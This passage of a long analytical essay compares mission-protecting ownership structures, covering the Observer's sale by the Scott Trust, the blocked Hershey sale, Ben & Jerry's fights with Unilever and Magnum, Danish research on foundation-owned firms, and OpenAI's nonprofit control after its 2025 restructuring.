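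Journalists at both papers went on strike in December 2024, the company's first walkout since 1971. Prospect's *The Observer strike is about the future of liberal journalism* reported angry letters to the trust from foreign correspondents and many of the papers' best-known writers. Many staff thought the trust was gambling with the Observer's future, and the magazine described the deal as "essentially gifting" the paper to Tortoise.

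The trust replied that the Observer and the Guardian faced different challenges and needed different solutions, and that Tortoise would bring investment and build the digital presence the Observer lacked. In Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, described its responsibility as securing the independence "of the Guardian in perpetuity". On that reading, the trust had to decide the Observer's future carefully but was not obliged to keep the paper permanently.

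The wording of the core purpose supports the trust, but the critics had a better case under the trust's secondary aim of promoting press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere. They could say that an owner with a fund of more than £1.2 billion serves liberal journalism best by keeping a liberal newspaper. The trust could answer that two independent liberal publishers are better than one. The aim is too broad to settle the disagreement, and the journalists had no way to make the trust adopt their interpretation.

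The Observer's protection is now much weaker than the Guardian's. With 9% of the shares, the trust cannot by itself block a change to Tortoise's articles. Unless the sale contract gives the trust a veto, it would have to rely on persuasion and Tortoise's promises if Tortoise later wanted to resell the paper.

The sale of the Observer does not seem to have hurt the Guardian financially. It removed about £18 million of annual print revenue, but the group's total revenue rose by £6 million to £282 million in the year to March 2026. Its editorial staff fell from 913 to 865 through redundancies and transfers linked to the sale. These figures don't show whether the Observer made or lost money, because the sale removed its costs as well as its revenue.

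### Money or conviction

The Guardian's independence has depended heavily on its endowment. Without it, even directors with the same beliefs would have had to find about £61 million elsewhere to cover the shortfalls of 2024 and 2025. They could have cut staff, charged for the website, borrowed, or accepted an investor who wanted influence in return.

One could object that the stewards' convictions mattered more. John Scott gave up a fortune before any endowment existed. Later trustees kept the group's profits for the Guardian for decades, and when they sold valuable businesses, they saved the proceeds for it too. The fund is partly a result of those convictions. Forgan took a similar view of the paper's standards. She told the inquiry that structures and codes "can only go so far", and that a media organisation's culture is by far the most effective guarantee.

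This objection is strongest when it concerns the Guardian's character. If directors with no interest in liberal journalism inherited the fund, the asset lock would stop them from taking the money but not from appointing a timid editor. Having enough money also didn't ensure that the trust would keep the Observer. It could have afforded to keep the paper for years, but sold it because its directors judged that selling was better.

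But conviction alone would not have paid for the Guardian's losses, and the fund makes it easier for directors to act on their beliefs. Recent directors have not had to choose between the paper's independence and its survival, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do if the money ran out. The fund is also due in large part to luck, because the group owned a large stake in a car-advertising business that became very valuable. Another company could copy the Scott Trust's articles, but it would still need money that comes without an investor's demands.

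## Hershey and Ben &amp; Jerry's: missions tested by a sale

The Scott Trust could sell the Observer because its core purpose named only the Guardian. In 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, thought they were also free to sell. Their trust existed to support a school, and its deed did not require them to keep the company, but a public official stopped them. Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, had already been sold in 2000 under a contract that was supposed to protect its mission.

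### The school trust's attempt to sell Hershey

Milton Hershey built a chocolate factory in Pennsylvania, a town around it and a boarding school for children in need. He put his shares into a charitable trust for the school. By 2002 the trust held about a third of the company's equity and three quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002).

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs the attempted sale day by day. The trustees wanted to diversify the school's investments, and their adviser later testified that the portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify, though not to sell the company. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the planned sale on 25 July 2002.

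Hershey's chief executive was in tears when he told staff about the planned sale, and he said publicly that he disagreed with it. The school's alumni association asked Fisher, whose office supervises charitable trusts, to remove the trustees. Six former trustees objected to the sale, and residents started a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher was running for governor, and both he and his opponent came out against the sale.

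In August, Fisher asked the local court responsible for the trust to make any sale subject to the court's approval, and then to pause the sale process. At the hearing, a former chief executive of Hershey predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close the old factory. The trustees' adviser admitted that the trust had always earned enough to run the school. The judge granted a temporary injunction the next day, 4 September.

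The trustees appealed, but met on 17 September to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. After ten hours the trustees voted ten to seven to reject both. An appeal court upheld the injunction the following day, but no court made a final ruling that a sale would breach the trust. Ten of the 17 trustees soon left the board, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale.

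The dispute also led Pennsylvania legislators to give Hershey a mission lock that its founder had not written. Under an amendment to state law signed in November 2002, trustees of a charitable trust must consider how their decisions affect a community that depends on a business the trust owns. Before they sell control of a listed company that the trust's founder gave it, they must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees. If the attorney general objects, they must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the sale is necessary either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

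### The cost of keeping the company

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of the failed sale with an event study, a method that separates a share price's reaction to news from general market movements. They measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500 over the 100 trading days before the announcement and used this to calculate an expected return for each later day. They then subtracted the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

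| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trustees plan to sell | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge grants injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancy in the last row.)

An ordinary swing in one company's share price can look like a reaction to news, so Klick and Sitkoff also measured Hershey's abnormal returns on 600 random days. The July rise and the fall on 18 September still stood out clearly, but the reaction to the injunction no longer met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Some competitors' shares also rose on 25 July, and allowing for that reduces Hershey's abnormal gain to 22.6%.

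Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, or 15% of its value. These estimates look somewhat too high. The 25.5% gain is a percentage of Hershey's market value before the jump, about $8.5 billion, but Klick and Sitkoff apply it to the value after the jump, $10.7 billion. Using the earlier value gives losses of about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and just under $700 million for the trust.

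### A mission saved or a charity harmed

People who think Fisher saved a mission are thinking of Milton Hershey's whole project. Fisher's office argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The judge wrote of a "symbiotic relationship among the School, the community, and the Company". August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend that without Hershey, "we lose that identity".

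The critics first cite the deed, which devotes the trust's income exclusively to the school and gives the trustees full power over its investments. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* adds that Hershey considered selling the company more than once, and accuses the attorney general and the courts of overturning basic principles of trust law.

The critics read the deed more accurately. It mentions the school but not the town or its jobs, which Fisher protected at the school's expense. But it is less clear how much the children lost, because the trust already earned more than the school spent. Klick and Sitkoff themselves complain that $8.8 billion of assets served only about 1,700 pupils by the mid-2000s. More money would have helped only if the trustees had used it to teach more children or teach them better. The stronger objection is that the school still depended heavily on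 one company's fortunes.

Klick and Sitkoff also argue that blocking the sale made society as a whole worse off. In their view, capable trustees would already have used their votes to obtain whatever gains a buyer could. This criticism is fair if the buyer's gains would have come from managing Hershey better. But if they would have come from closing the old factory, part of the shareholders' gain would have been the town's loss, which share prices don't measure. The town's victory was incomplete, because Hershey announced layoffs in 2007 while the trust still controlled it.

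### Ben & Jerry's contract with Unilever

Unilever, the consumer goods group, offered $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's in 2000, or $326 million in total, according to Just Food. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) disputes the popular story that the law forced the directors to accept. Two years before the offer, Vermont had passed a law that let directors consider more than shareholders' wealth.

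The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, negotiated unusual protections for the company's social mission. The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), set up a board of 11 directors. The existing directors filled seven seats by staying on or choosing other people. Meadowbrook Lane, an investment group, chose two directors, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive had the last seat.

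Each group of directors nominated its own successors every year, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove one of the seven independent directors only if a majority of the seven asked it to. On paper, the independent directors chose each other, much as the Scott Trust's do, but this depended on Unilever keeping its promise about how it would use its votes.

| Matter | Who decides under the 2000 agreement |
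|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides cannot agree |
| Hiring, pay and removal of the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
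| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever |

The agreement doesn't specify what happens when a decision concerns both the social mission and finance or operations, as most expensive decisions do.

The merger agreement let two directors, acting jointly, enforce particular promises by Unilever, such as paying a livable wage, keeping substantial operations in Vermont for five years and providing $5 million for a social venture fund. It did not let them enforce the board's authority over the social mission. Food Online (2000) overstated their right when it reported that they could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. Individual directors could also sue if Unilever broke the rules on appointing or removing them. To defend the mission, Ben & Jerry's had to sue as a company, even though Unilever owned all its shares.

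Changing the agreement requires consent from both sides. For Ben & Jerry's, a majority of the directors who have served since April 2000 must agree, and the text has no rule for who decides once the last of them has left.

### The Israeli business

For years the arrangement seemed to work. In the Ben & Jerry's *Verified Complaint* (2022), the board said it had objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had dropped the plan. The complaint also quotes Unilever's chief lawyer on the 2000 deal, who thought the board would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

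In May 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever said publicly that it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. But in June 2022 it announced that it had sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, which would keep selling in the West Bank. The board sued Unilever within a week.

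Unilever argued that the agreement gave it responsibility for financial and operational decisions, including this sale. It also had practical reasons to settle the matter, since the licensee had sued to keep the business and several American states had divested from Unilever under laws against boycotts of Israel.

Both sides had a serious case. The board relied on its power to block uses of the trademark, but that power covers actions by the chief executive, and Unilever had made the deal itself. However, another clause forbids Unilever to stop Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations under the agreement, and the board argued that these included protecting the brand.

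In August 2022, a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that the sale would cause irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement stated that any breach would. The two sides settled in December, and the licensee kept the business.

### The move to Magnum and the end of the independent board

The board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of silencing the brand's political statements. In 2025 the board accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the brand's activism. Unilever said it had tried to follow the correct process. The board could complain that Unilever had not consulted it properly, but the contract gave it no veto over who ran the brand.

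Greenfield resigned that September. In a letter reported by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had protected the company's social mission "in perpetuity" but that the company had lost its independence to speak out.

By then Unilever was separating its ice cream business, a plan that *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) dates to March 2024. The Magnum Ice Cream Company became independent in December 2025, with Ben & Jerry's among its brands and Unilever as a large shareholder. The merger agreement binds the parties' successors, so the change of parent should not by itself have ended the board's rights.

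Within weeks, six of the eight directors had stepped down, and the two who remained were both linked to the parent company or Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (January 2026). A new nine-year term limit, which also counted past service, had ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

Magnum has a case for limiting directors' terms. Many companies do so, and Britain's corporate governance code treats nine years as the normal maximum for a chair. A board whose members choose each other can also become hard to correct, as critics of steward-ownership often point out. But the agreement contains no term limit. It requires Unilever to elect the candidates the directors nominate each year and forbids it to remove them on its own initiative, so a retroactive limit looks like a way around both rules.

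Magnum also objected to Mittal personally, calling her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If that is accurate, Magnum had a duty to its staff to act. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) replies that the complaint about a toxic workplace identified neither the comments nor the people who heard them. Her critics also accused her of wasting resources, partly because she had opposed ingredient changes that she feared would lower the products' quality. If that was her reason, she was doing her job, since the agreement made the board responsible for protecting product standards.

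The foundation has its own dispute with Magnum. The charity depends on a yearly contribution that Ben & Jerry's promised in the merger agreement, originally $1.1 million and adjusted for inflation and sales. After the first ten years, the company could end the contributions if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The foundation could also lose this funding if a trustee disparages the company, its products or its management, so it is risky for trustees to criticise the parent in public.

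*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the foundation accused Magnum of cutting off its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. Moneywise reports that the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. Claims about payments and governance survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever as the defendant (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Magnum welcomed the ruling (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the dispute was about whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

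Cohen had earlier accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum answered that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). Each side can cite the mission's wording. The articles attached to the merger agreement call the mission "progressive, nonpartisan", so Magnum could object to attacks on a particular politician. The same articles commit the company to seeking peace and justice, and it took controversial positions long before the sale, such as co-sponsoring a newspaper advertisement against American military action in the Gulf in 1990.

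### A public official and a private board

Fisher's authority came from the law, so Hershey's trustees could not dismiss him, cut his budget or change the terms of his office, and he needed no contract with them to go to court. Ben & Jerry's independent directors got their authority from an agreement with Unilever, which elected them and paid for much of the mission they were protecting. When relations broke down, they had to go to court to enforce that agreement against their own shareholder. Fisher stopped a $12.5 billion sale in under two months, while Ben & Jerry's board has spent years in court and lost most of its seats.

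But the directors knew and cared about the mission, and protecting it was their main job. Fisher had many other duties and an election to win. His advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, though he lost. An attorney general can just as easily ignore a charity whose problems interest few voters, and other people often have no right to sue in his place. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the school's alumni association could not sue the trustees. State attorneys general later had to decide how far to press OpenAI's charity, which controlled a much larger business.

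The Ben & Jerry's board would have been harder to remove if it had held a golden share with the right to elect the independent directors itself. Unilever would then have had to win a lawsuit to replace them, whereas under the actual agreement the directors had to win one to stay. An endowment paid in full at the sale would also have let the foundation criticise Unilever without risking its own income. Unilever might have refused these terms or offered less for the company, but the sellers could still bargain over them in 2000.

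## What studies of many firms show

The companies in the previous sections are well known, often because of an attempted sale or a dispute over their purpose, so they are a poor guide to how foundation-owned companies usually fare. Researchers have therefore studied larger samples, mostly in Denmark, which has many such companies and an official register of the foundations that own them.

### Danish companies from 2003 to 2012

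*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. It leaves out financial firms and companies with assets below 1 million kroner (about €130,000). The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and industry, and also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

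They estimated that a foundation-owned company has a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10% for other companies. At constant rates, about 3% of foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of the others would be lost each year. These losses include mergers and takeovers as well as bankruptcies, so a thriving company that is absorbed by a rival counts the same as one that fails.

The table gives their other main results, for companies that had not made an operating loss the year before.

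| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family-owned companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Odds of closing or disappearing in a merger that year | about 36% lower | no clear difference |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

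Equity is the funding a company gets from its owners, including profits they have left in the business. A company with more equity borrows less and can absorb larger losses. The index combines nine measures from company accounts, such as research spending and how soon debts fall due. The gap in the index is small compared with the average score of 0.46, and it comes mainly from financing. Thomsen and colleagues found no reliable difference on the employee measures.

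Most of the differences shrink when studies compare foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones. Much of the apparent benefit of a foundation may therefore come from having one committed owner, which a family can also be. A founder who gives a family company to a foundation might see little change in how it borrows or invests for some years. The advantage would come later, when heirs might otherwise have quarrelled or sold the company.

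Managers usually leave foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but after a loss, departures rose more at foundation-owned companies, by enough to close that gap. The difference in the increase was even larger when compared with family-owned companies, where a manager may have to dismiss a relative. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's decision to replace the company's leaders in 2025 fits this pattern. The finding also partly answers the worry that managers without ordinary shareholders can keep their jobs however badly they do.

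### Profit and investment

Economists have a standard reason to expect foundation-owned companies to perform poorly. The foundation's directors earn nothing extra when profits rise, so they have little personal reason to fight waste.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) tested this prediction on 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, meaning each company's largest owner was a foundation with at least 20% of the votes. The rest were family-owned or investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries.

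The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others. Their yearly operating profit before depreciation averaged 12.1% of assets, compared with 10% for the others. They also put about one percentage point more of their assets into capital spending each year; the average for the whole sample was 7.6%.

Investors also valued foundation-owned companies more highly. The researchers measured this with Tobin's q, defined here as the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. The average was 1.63 for foundation-owned companies and 1.32 for the others. But the medians were much closer, at 1.07 and 0.95, so a minority of very highly valued companies must account for much of the gap between the averages. The premium was by far the largest in drugs, medical equipment and healthcare.

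The sample is also uneven. More than half of the yearly observations of foundation-owned companies come from Denmark, India and Austria, and about 2% come from the United States. An American founder can learn little from these averages about how a purpose trust or a charity would perform as an owner.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on profits. Schröder and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies protected employment better during the financial crisis of 2008. But the test used only 197 observations, and their estimate implies that foundation ownership almost doubled a company's workforce, which is hard to believe. They also found lower labour costs per employee at foundation-owned companies, whereas earlier Danish research they cite found higher wages. This evidence is too weak to show that the large job cuts at Bosch and Novo Nordisk are unusual for foundation-owned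 companies.

Several foundations that control companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund this research. That is no reason to reject the results, but they would be more convincing if researchers with other funding repeated them.

### How selection could produce the survival gap

A founder whose business is failing has little to give away, and a foundation usually receives a company that has already survived its riskiest years. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection explains part of the survival gap between foundation-owned companies and others.

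An example shows how large that part could be. Suppose 1,000 companies open in the same year with the same risk of closing. After 20 years 320 are left, and after 40 years 100. In year 20, the founders of 32 randomly chosen survivors give their companies to foundations. Assume that foundation ownership has no effect on the companies.

Ten of those 32 companies (31%) reach the age of 40, compared with 90 of the other 968 (9%). This gap is almost the same as the one in the Danish data, even though foundation ownership had no effect. The gap arises because the 968 include hundreds of companies that closed before any founder could have given them away. A fair comparison would use only the 288 others that were still open in year 20, and 90 of those, also 31%, reach the age of 40.

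Founders don't choose at random which companies to give to foundations. If they mostly gave away their strongest ones, foundation-owned companies would do better even in an otherwise fair comparison.

The yearly odds of closing in the table are less exposed to this problem because the companies compared were all open in the same year. But the comparison does not adjust for age, and older companies may close less often whoever owns them.

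Schröder and Thomsen argue that selection is unlikely to explain their results on profits. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders can predict profits that far ahead. Any initial advantage should also have faded, yet companies that foundations had owned for more than 45 years outperformed those with newer foundations.

This reply is reasonable, but it does not account for missing companies. The researchers identified foundation-owned companies from 2020 ownership data, so a company that failed in 2005, or whose foundation sold it in 2010, would probably not be in the sample. Older foundations have also had more time to lose a weak company. Their results could therefore look better because the failures are no longer in the sample.

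The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, is one owner that would be missing. It controlled the drug maker Wellcome until 1995, when the trustees sold their remaining shares to a rival, Glaxo. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the trust had struggled to balance the company's need to reinvest against its own need for steady income, and all its assets were tied to one business. The trust is now one of Europe's largest nonprofits and draws its income from a diversified portfolio. A study of corporate survival would count the drug maker as a loss, but the sale may well have served the trust's medical purpose better than keeping the company. Hershey's trustees wanted to diversify for similar reasons, but Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped them.

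Schröder and Thomsen conclude that foundation ownership is financially competitive but not inherently superior. This should reassure a founder who fears that a foundation would ruin the business, but it does not assure the founder that the business will do what he or she wanted.

### What the figures leave out

A company can survive, earn high profits and borrow little while abandoning its mission. Marlow Filters, the invented company that gradually shifts from serving villages to serving hotels, could score well on every measure discussed so far.

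Schröder and Thomsen collected 190 statements of purpose, mission or vision from annual reports, websites and other public sources. They found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to state a purpose beyond profit. But they didn't check whether the companies acted on these statements, so Marlow Filters would count as having such a purpose as long as "safe water" was still on its website.

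Another study by Schröder and a co-author covered 28 countries. It found that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings than family-owned and investor-owned companies. The co-author summarises the study in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article.

Eldar and Ørberg doubt that these ratings capture real social benefits, because critics have found them inconsistent and uninformative. They also note that IKEA and Carlsberg, which foundations control, have climate targets much like those of their investor-owned counterparts Target and Heineken. Four companies are too few to prove much, but a more basic problem is that a general rating doesn't measure whether a company is pursuing its particular mission. A company founded to treat a rare disease could stop making the drug and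 still raise its ESG score that year by cutting emissions.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of mission drift is a Danish government survey, cited by Eldar and Ørberg, which found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations distributed nothing in 1982. The foundations put 78% of that year's income into building up their finances. Denmark passed a stricter law in 1984.

A year without grants is not always a breach, since a foundation may need to rebuild its reserves or support its company through a recession. But it is unlikely that nearly two thirds of the foundations had such a reason in the same year. The survey suggests that many had kept their companies but neglected the people they were meant to help. Eldar and Ørberg believe that regulation has since largely solved this problem in Europe. They cite the current rules and cases in which authorities enforced them, but no later survey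 that would confirm it.

None of these studies measures mission drift in the companies' conduct. To do that, researchers would have to turn each company's purpose into something they could count, such as the share of Marlow's filters that go to villages, and track it for decades, including at companies that failed or changed hands. The results for foundations are also weak evidence about public benefit corporations, which can have ordinary owners.

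### Why some missions drift more easily

Without direct measurements, incentives are the best guide to where companies are likely to drift from their missions. Eldar and Ørberg base their argument about these incentives on their distinction between companies that fund a nonprofit's work and companies that pursue a social aim themselves.

A company that only has to fund a charity is easier to supervise. Its outside investors share the charity's interest in profit, and a regulator can see from the accounts how much the charity gave away.

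Eldar and Ørberg think drift is more likely when the business itself is supposed to carry out the mission. Hiring people whom other employers reject, or using a cleaner process, costs more, so managers can raise profits by doing less of it, and outside investors gain if they do. A company that drifts may also keep the donations and higher prices that its social reputation brought.

A specific mission is easier to protect. The Greyston Bakery, an American company owned by a nonprofit, hires people without interviews or background checks, so that people with criminal records or long spells of unemployment can get work. An auditor could check whether it still does this, and Eldar and Ørberg recommend official certification for companies that serve a definite group in this way.

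They accept that certification works badly for aims such as a healthy environment or the responsible use of new technology, because nobody agrees on how to measure success. For these aims, they propose that the nonprofit publish how its company pursues the mission, and that a public authority investigate and impose penalties if the company has largely abandoned it. Their model is the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. But the cases they cite to show its effectiveness mostly concern misspent money, such as a charity's spending on luxury travel, which is much easier to detect than a gradual change in what a company considers responsible.

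### Why American law restricts private foundations

European countries generally let a foundation control a company and then supervise the foundation. American law instead limits how much of a company a private foundation may own. Private foundations are nonprofits that typically get their money from one donor or a few.

The rules date from 1969. Four years earlier, a Treasury report had described donors who put a family business into a foundation, took the tax benefits and kept running the business, while the foundation put off charitable spending year after year. The report relied largely on anecdotes, but Congress responded with strict limits. A private foundation must now distribute at least 5% of its assets each year. If it holds more than 20% of a company's voting stock and doesn't sell the excess in time, it faces a tax of up to 200%.

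An exception named after the food company Newman's Own lets a private foundation keep a business if the foundation owns all the voting rights and receives all the company's net operating income, and if the donor's family does not control both organisations. The company therefore cannot sell voting shares to investors or keep its profits to pay for growth. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could not meet these conditions, because outside investors hold voting shares in Novo Nordisk and the company keeps part of its profits for research.

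A second exception covers investments made mainly to advance the foundation's charitable purpose. It requires detailed monitoring and reports, and Eldar and Ørberg know of no private foundation that has used it to take control of a company.

Other nonprofits have far more freedom. A public charity, which usually has many donors or is an institution such as a university, can control a company without these limits on ownership or rules on payouts. The federal tax agency rarely checks whether the company serves the charity's mission, and state attorneys general have few resources to do so. How strict American law is therefore depends mainly on who funded the nonprofit, though the company's mission may be just as easy to neglect in either case.

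### Independence from investors or from founders

Eldar and Ørberg argue that this focus on donors is a mistake. Investors stand to gain if the company drops its mission, but a donor who owns no part of the company does not, and will often defend the mission. Eldar and Ørberg would therefore require the nonprofit's directors to be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the company, and make the nonprofit disclose who those investors are. No legal system they examined explicitly requires either.

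Schröder and Thomsen provide some indirect support. They compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, and found that the listed ones invested less and had a return on assets about three percentage points lower. Pressure from outside shareholders is one possible explanation, but companies also choose whether to list, often because they need capital. Lower profits are also not evidence of a weaker mission.

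There is also a case for keeping foundations somewhat independent of their founders. Eldar and Ørberg link many of the foundations that gave nothing away to self-dealing by donors' families and associates, but they argue that a general rule against founders' influence is unnecessary because the law now bans such transactions. The ban does not stop a family from losing interest in the mission or interpreting it in a way the founder would have rejected. At Patagonia, where the founder's family chooses the trust's leaders, that is a more realistic danger than pressure from investors, who have no votes.

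Eldar and Ørberg's priority makes more sense for a company that needs a lot of outside money. But they concede that formal independence may not be enough for such a company, because an investor can threaten to withhold capital or help a rival hire its staff. Their main example is OpenAI.

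## OpenAI: a nonprofit parent over a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity with no investors. It later took on investors in two stages, first with a limit on their profits and then without one. A nonprofit has kept formal control throughout, but that control now covers less than it used to.

### A charity takes on investors

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation*, filed in Delaware in December 2015, created a corporation without stock, so it had no shareholders who could take its profits or vote to change its purpose. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the nonprofit's charitable purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" rather than to serve anyone's private gain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well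 as people.

Delaware law normally lets the board of a nonprofit like OpenAI's parent amend its charter. The main outside check is Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because it holds charitable assets there.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research projects. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. Under a cap of 20 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $200 million. This loosened the original asset lock, but the subsidiary's operating agreement still put the charitable mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern any AGI OpenAI built. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology,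 but not to AGI.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and neither employees nor investors had a vote.

Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and its investors had other ways to put pressure on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Some investors considered suing. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

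The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced its company's leaders in 2025 without losing the business, because a company keeps its patents and factories when its management changes. OpenAI depended much more on researchers, who could take their knowledge elsewhere, and on computing power supplied by Microsoft. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have controlled a company with almost no employees.

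The episode is a poor test of whether the nonprofit would put safety before profit, because the board did not publicly say it had dismissed Altman over a safety decision. Employees could also have believed in the mission and thought the dismissal harmed it, although many held equity whose value was suddenly in doubt. The episode does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive can fail if the board cannot keep the staff. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the dismissal and Altman's return also set off the effort to restructure OpenAI.

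### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but would own a minority stake and support charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Ten days earlier, it had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

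The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's *Our structure* more mildly describes a "constructive dialogue" with their offices. OpenAI's leaders had proposed ending nonprofit control, so officials whom they could not dismiss probably contributed a good deal to its survival.

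The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously.

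| | 2015 | 2019 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | no investors | capped | uncapped |
| Where the mission comes before profit | everywhere | everywhere | in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's role | runs everything | manages the subsidiary | appoints the company's directors, approves certain changes and can halt releases |
| Who agreed to the structure | the founders | the nonprofit's leaders | the nonprofit's board, with no objection from the attorneys general |

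The Foundation also lost its special right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls this "a poignant loss", because the original plan allowed OpenAI to build AGI and decide not to sell it.

### What the attorneys general secured

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which work much like a golden share. They give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a veto over certain decisions, including amending the public benefit, selling material assets, and creating new shares with voting rights over directors. A buyer therefore needs the Foundation's consent to acquire the business without its charter.

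The conditions appear in several documents, and some are easier to change than others. The table is based on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

| Condition | Where it is | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | The company's charter | The Foundation's written approval, after 21 days' notice to California |
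| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | The company's charter | The Foundation's written approval, after 21 days' notice to California |
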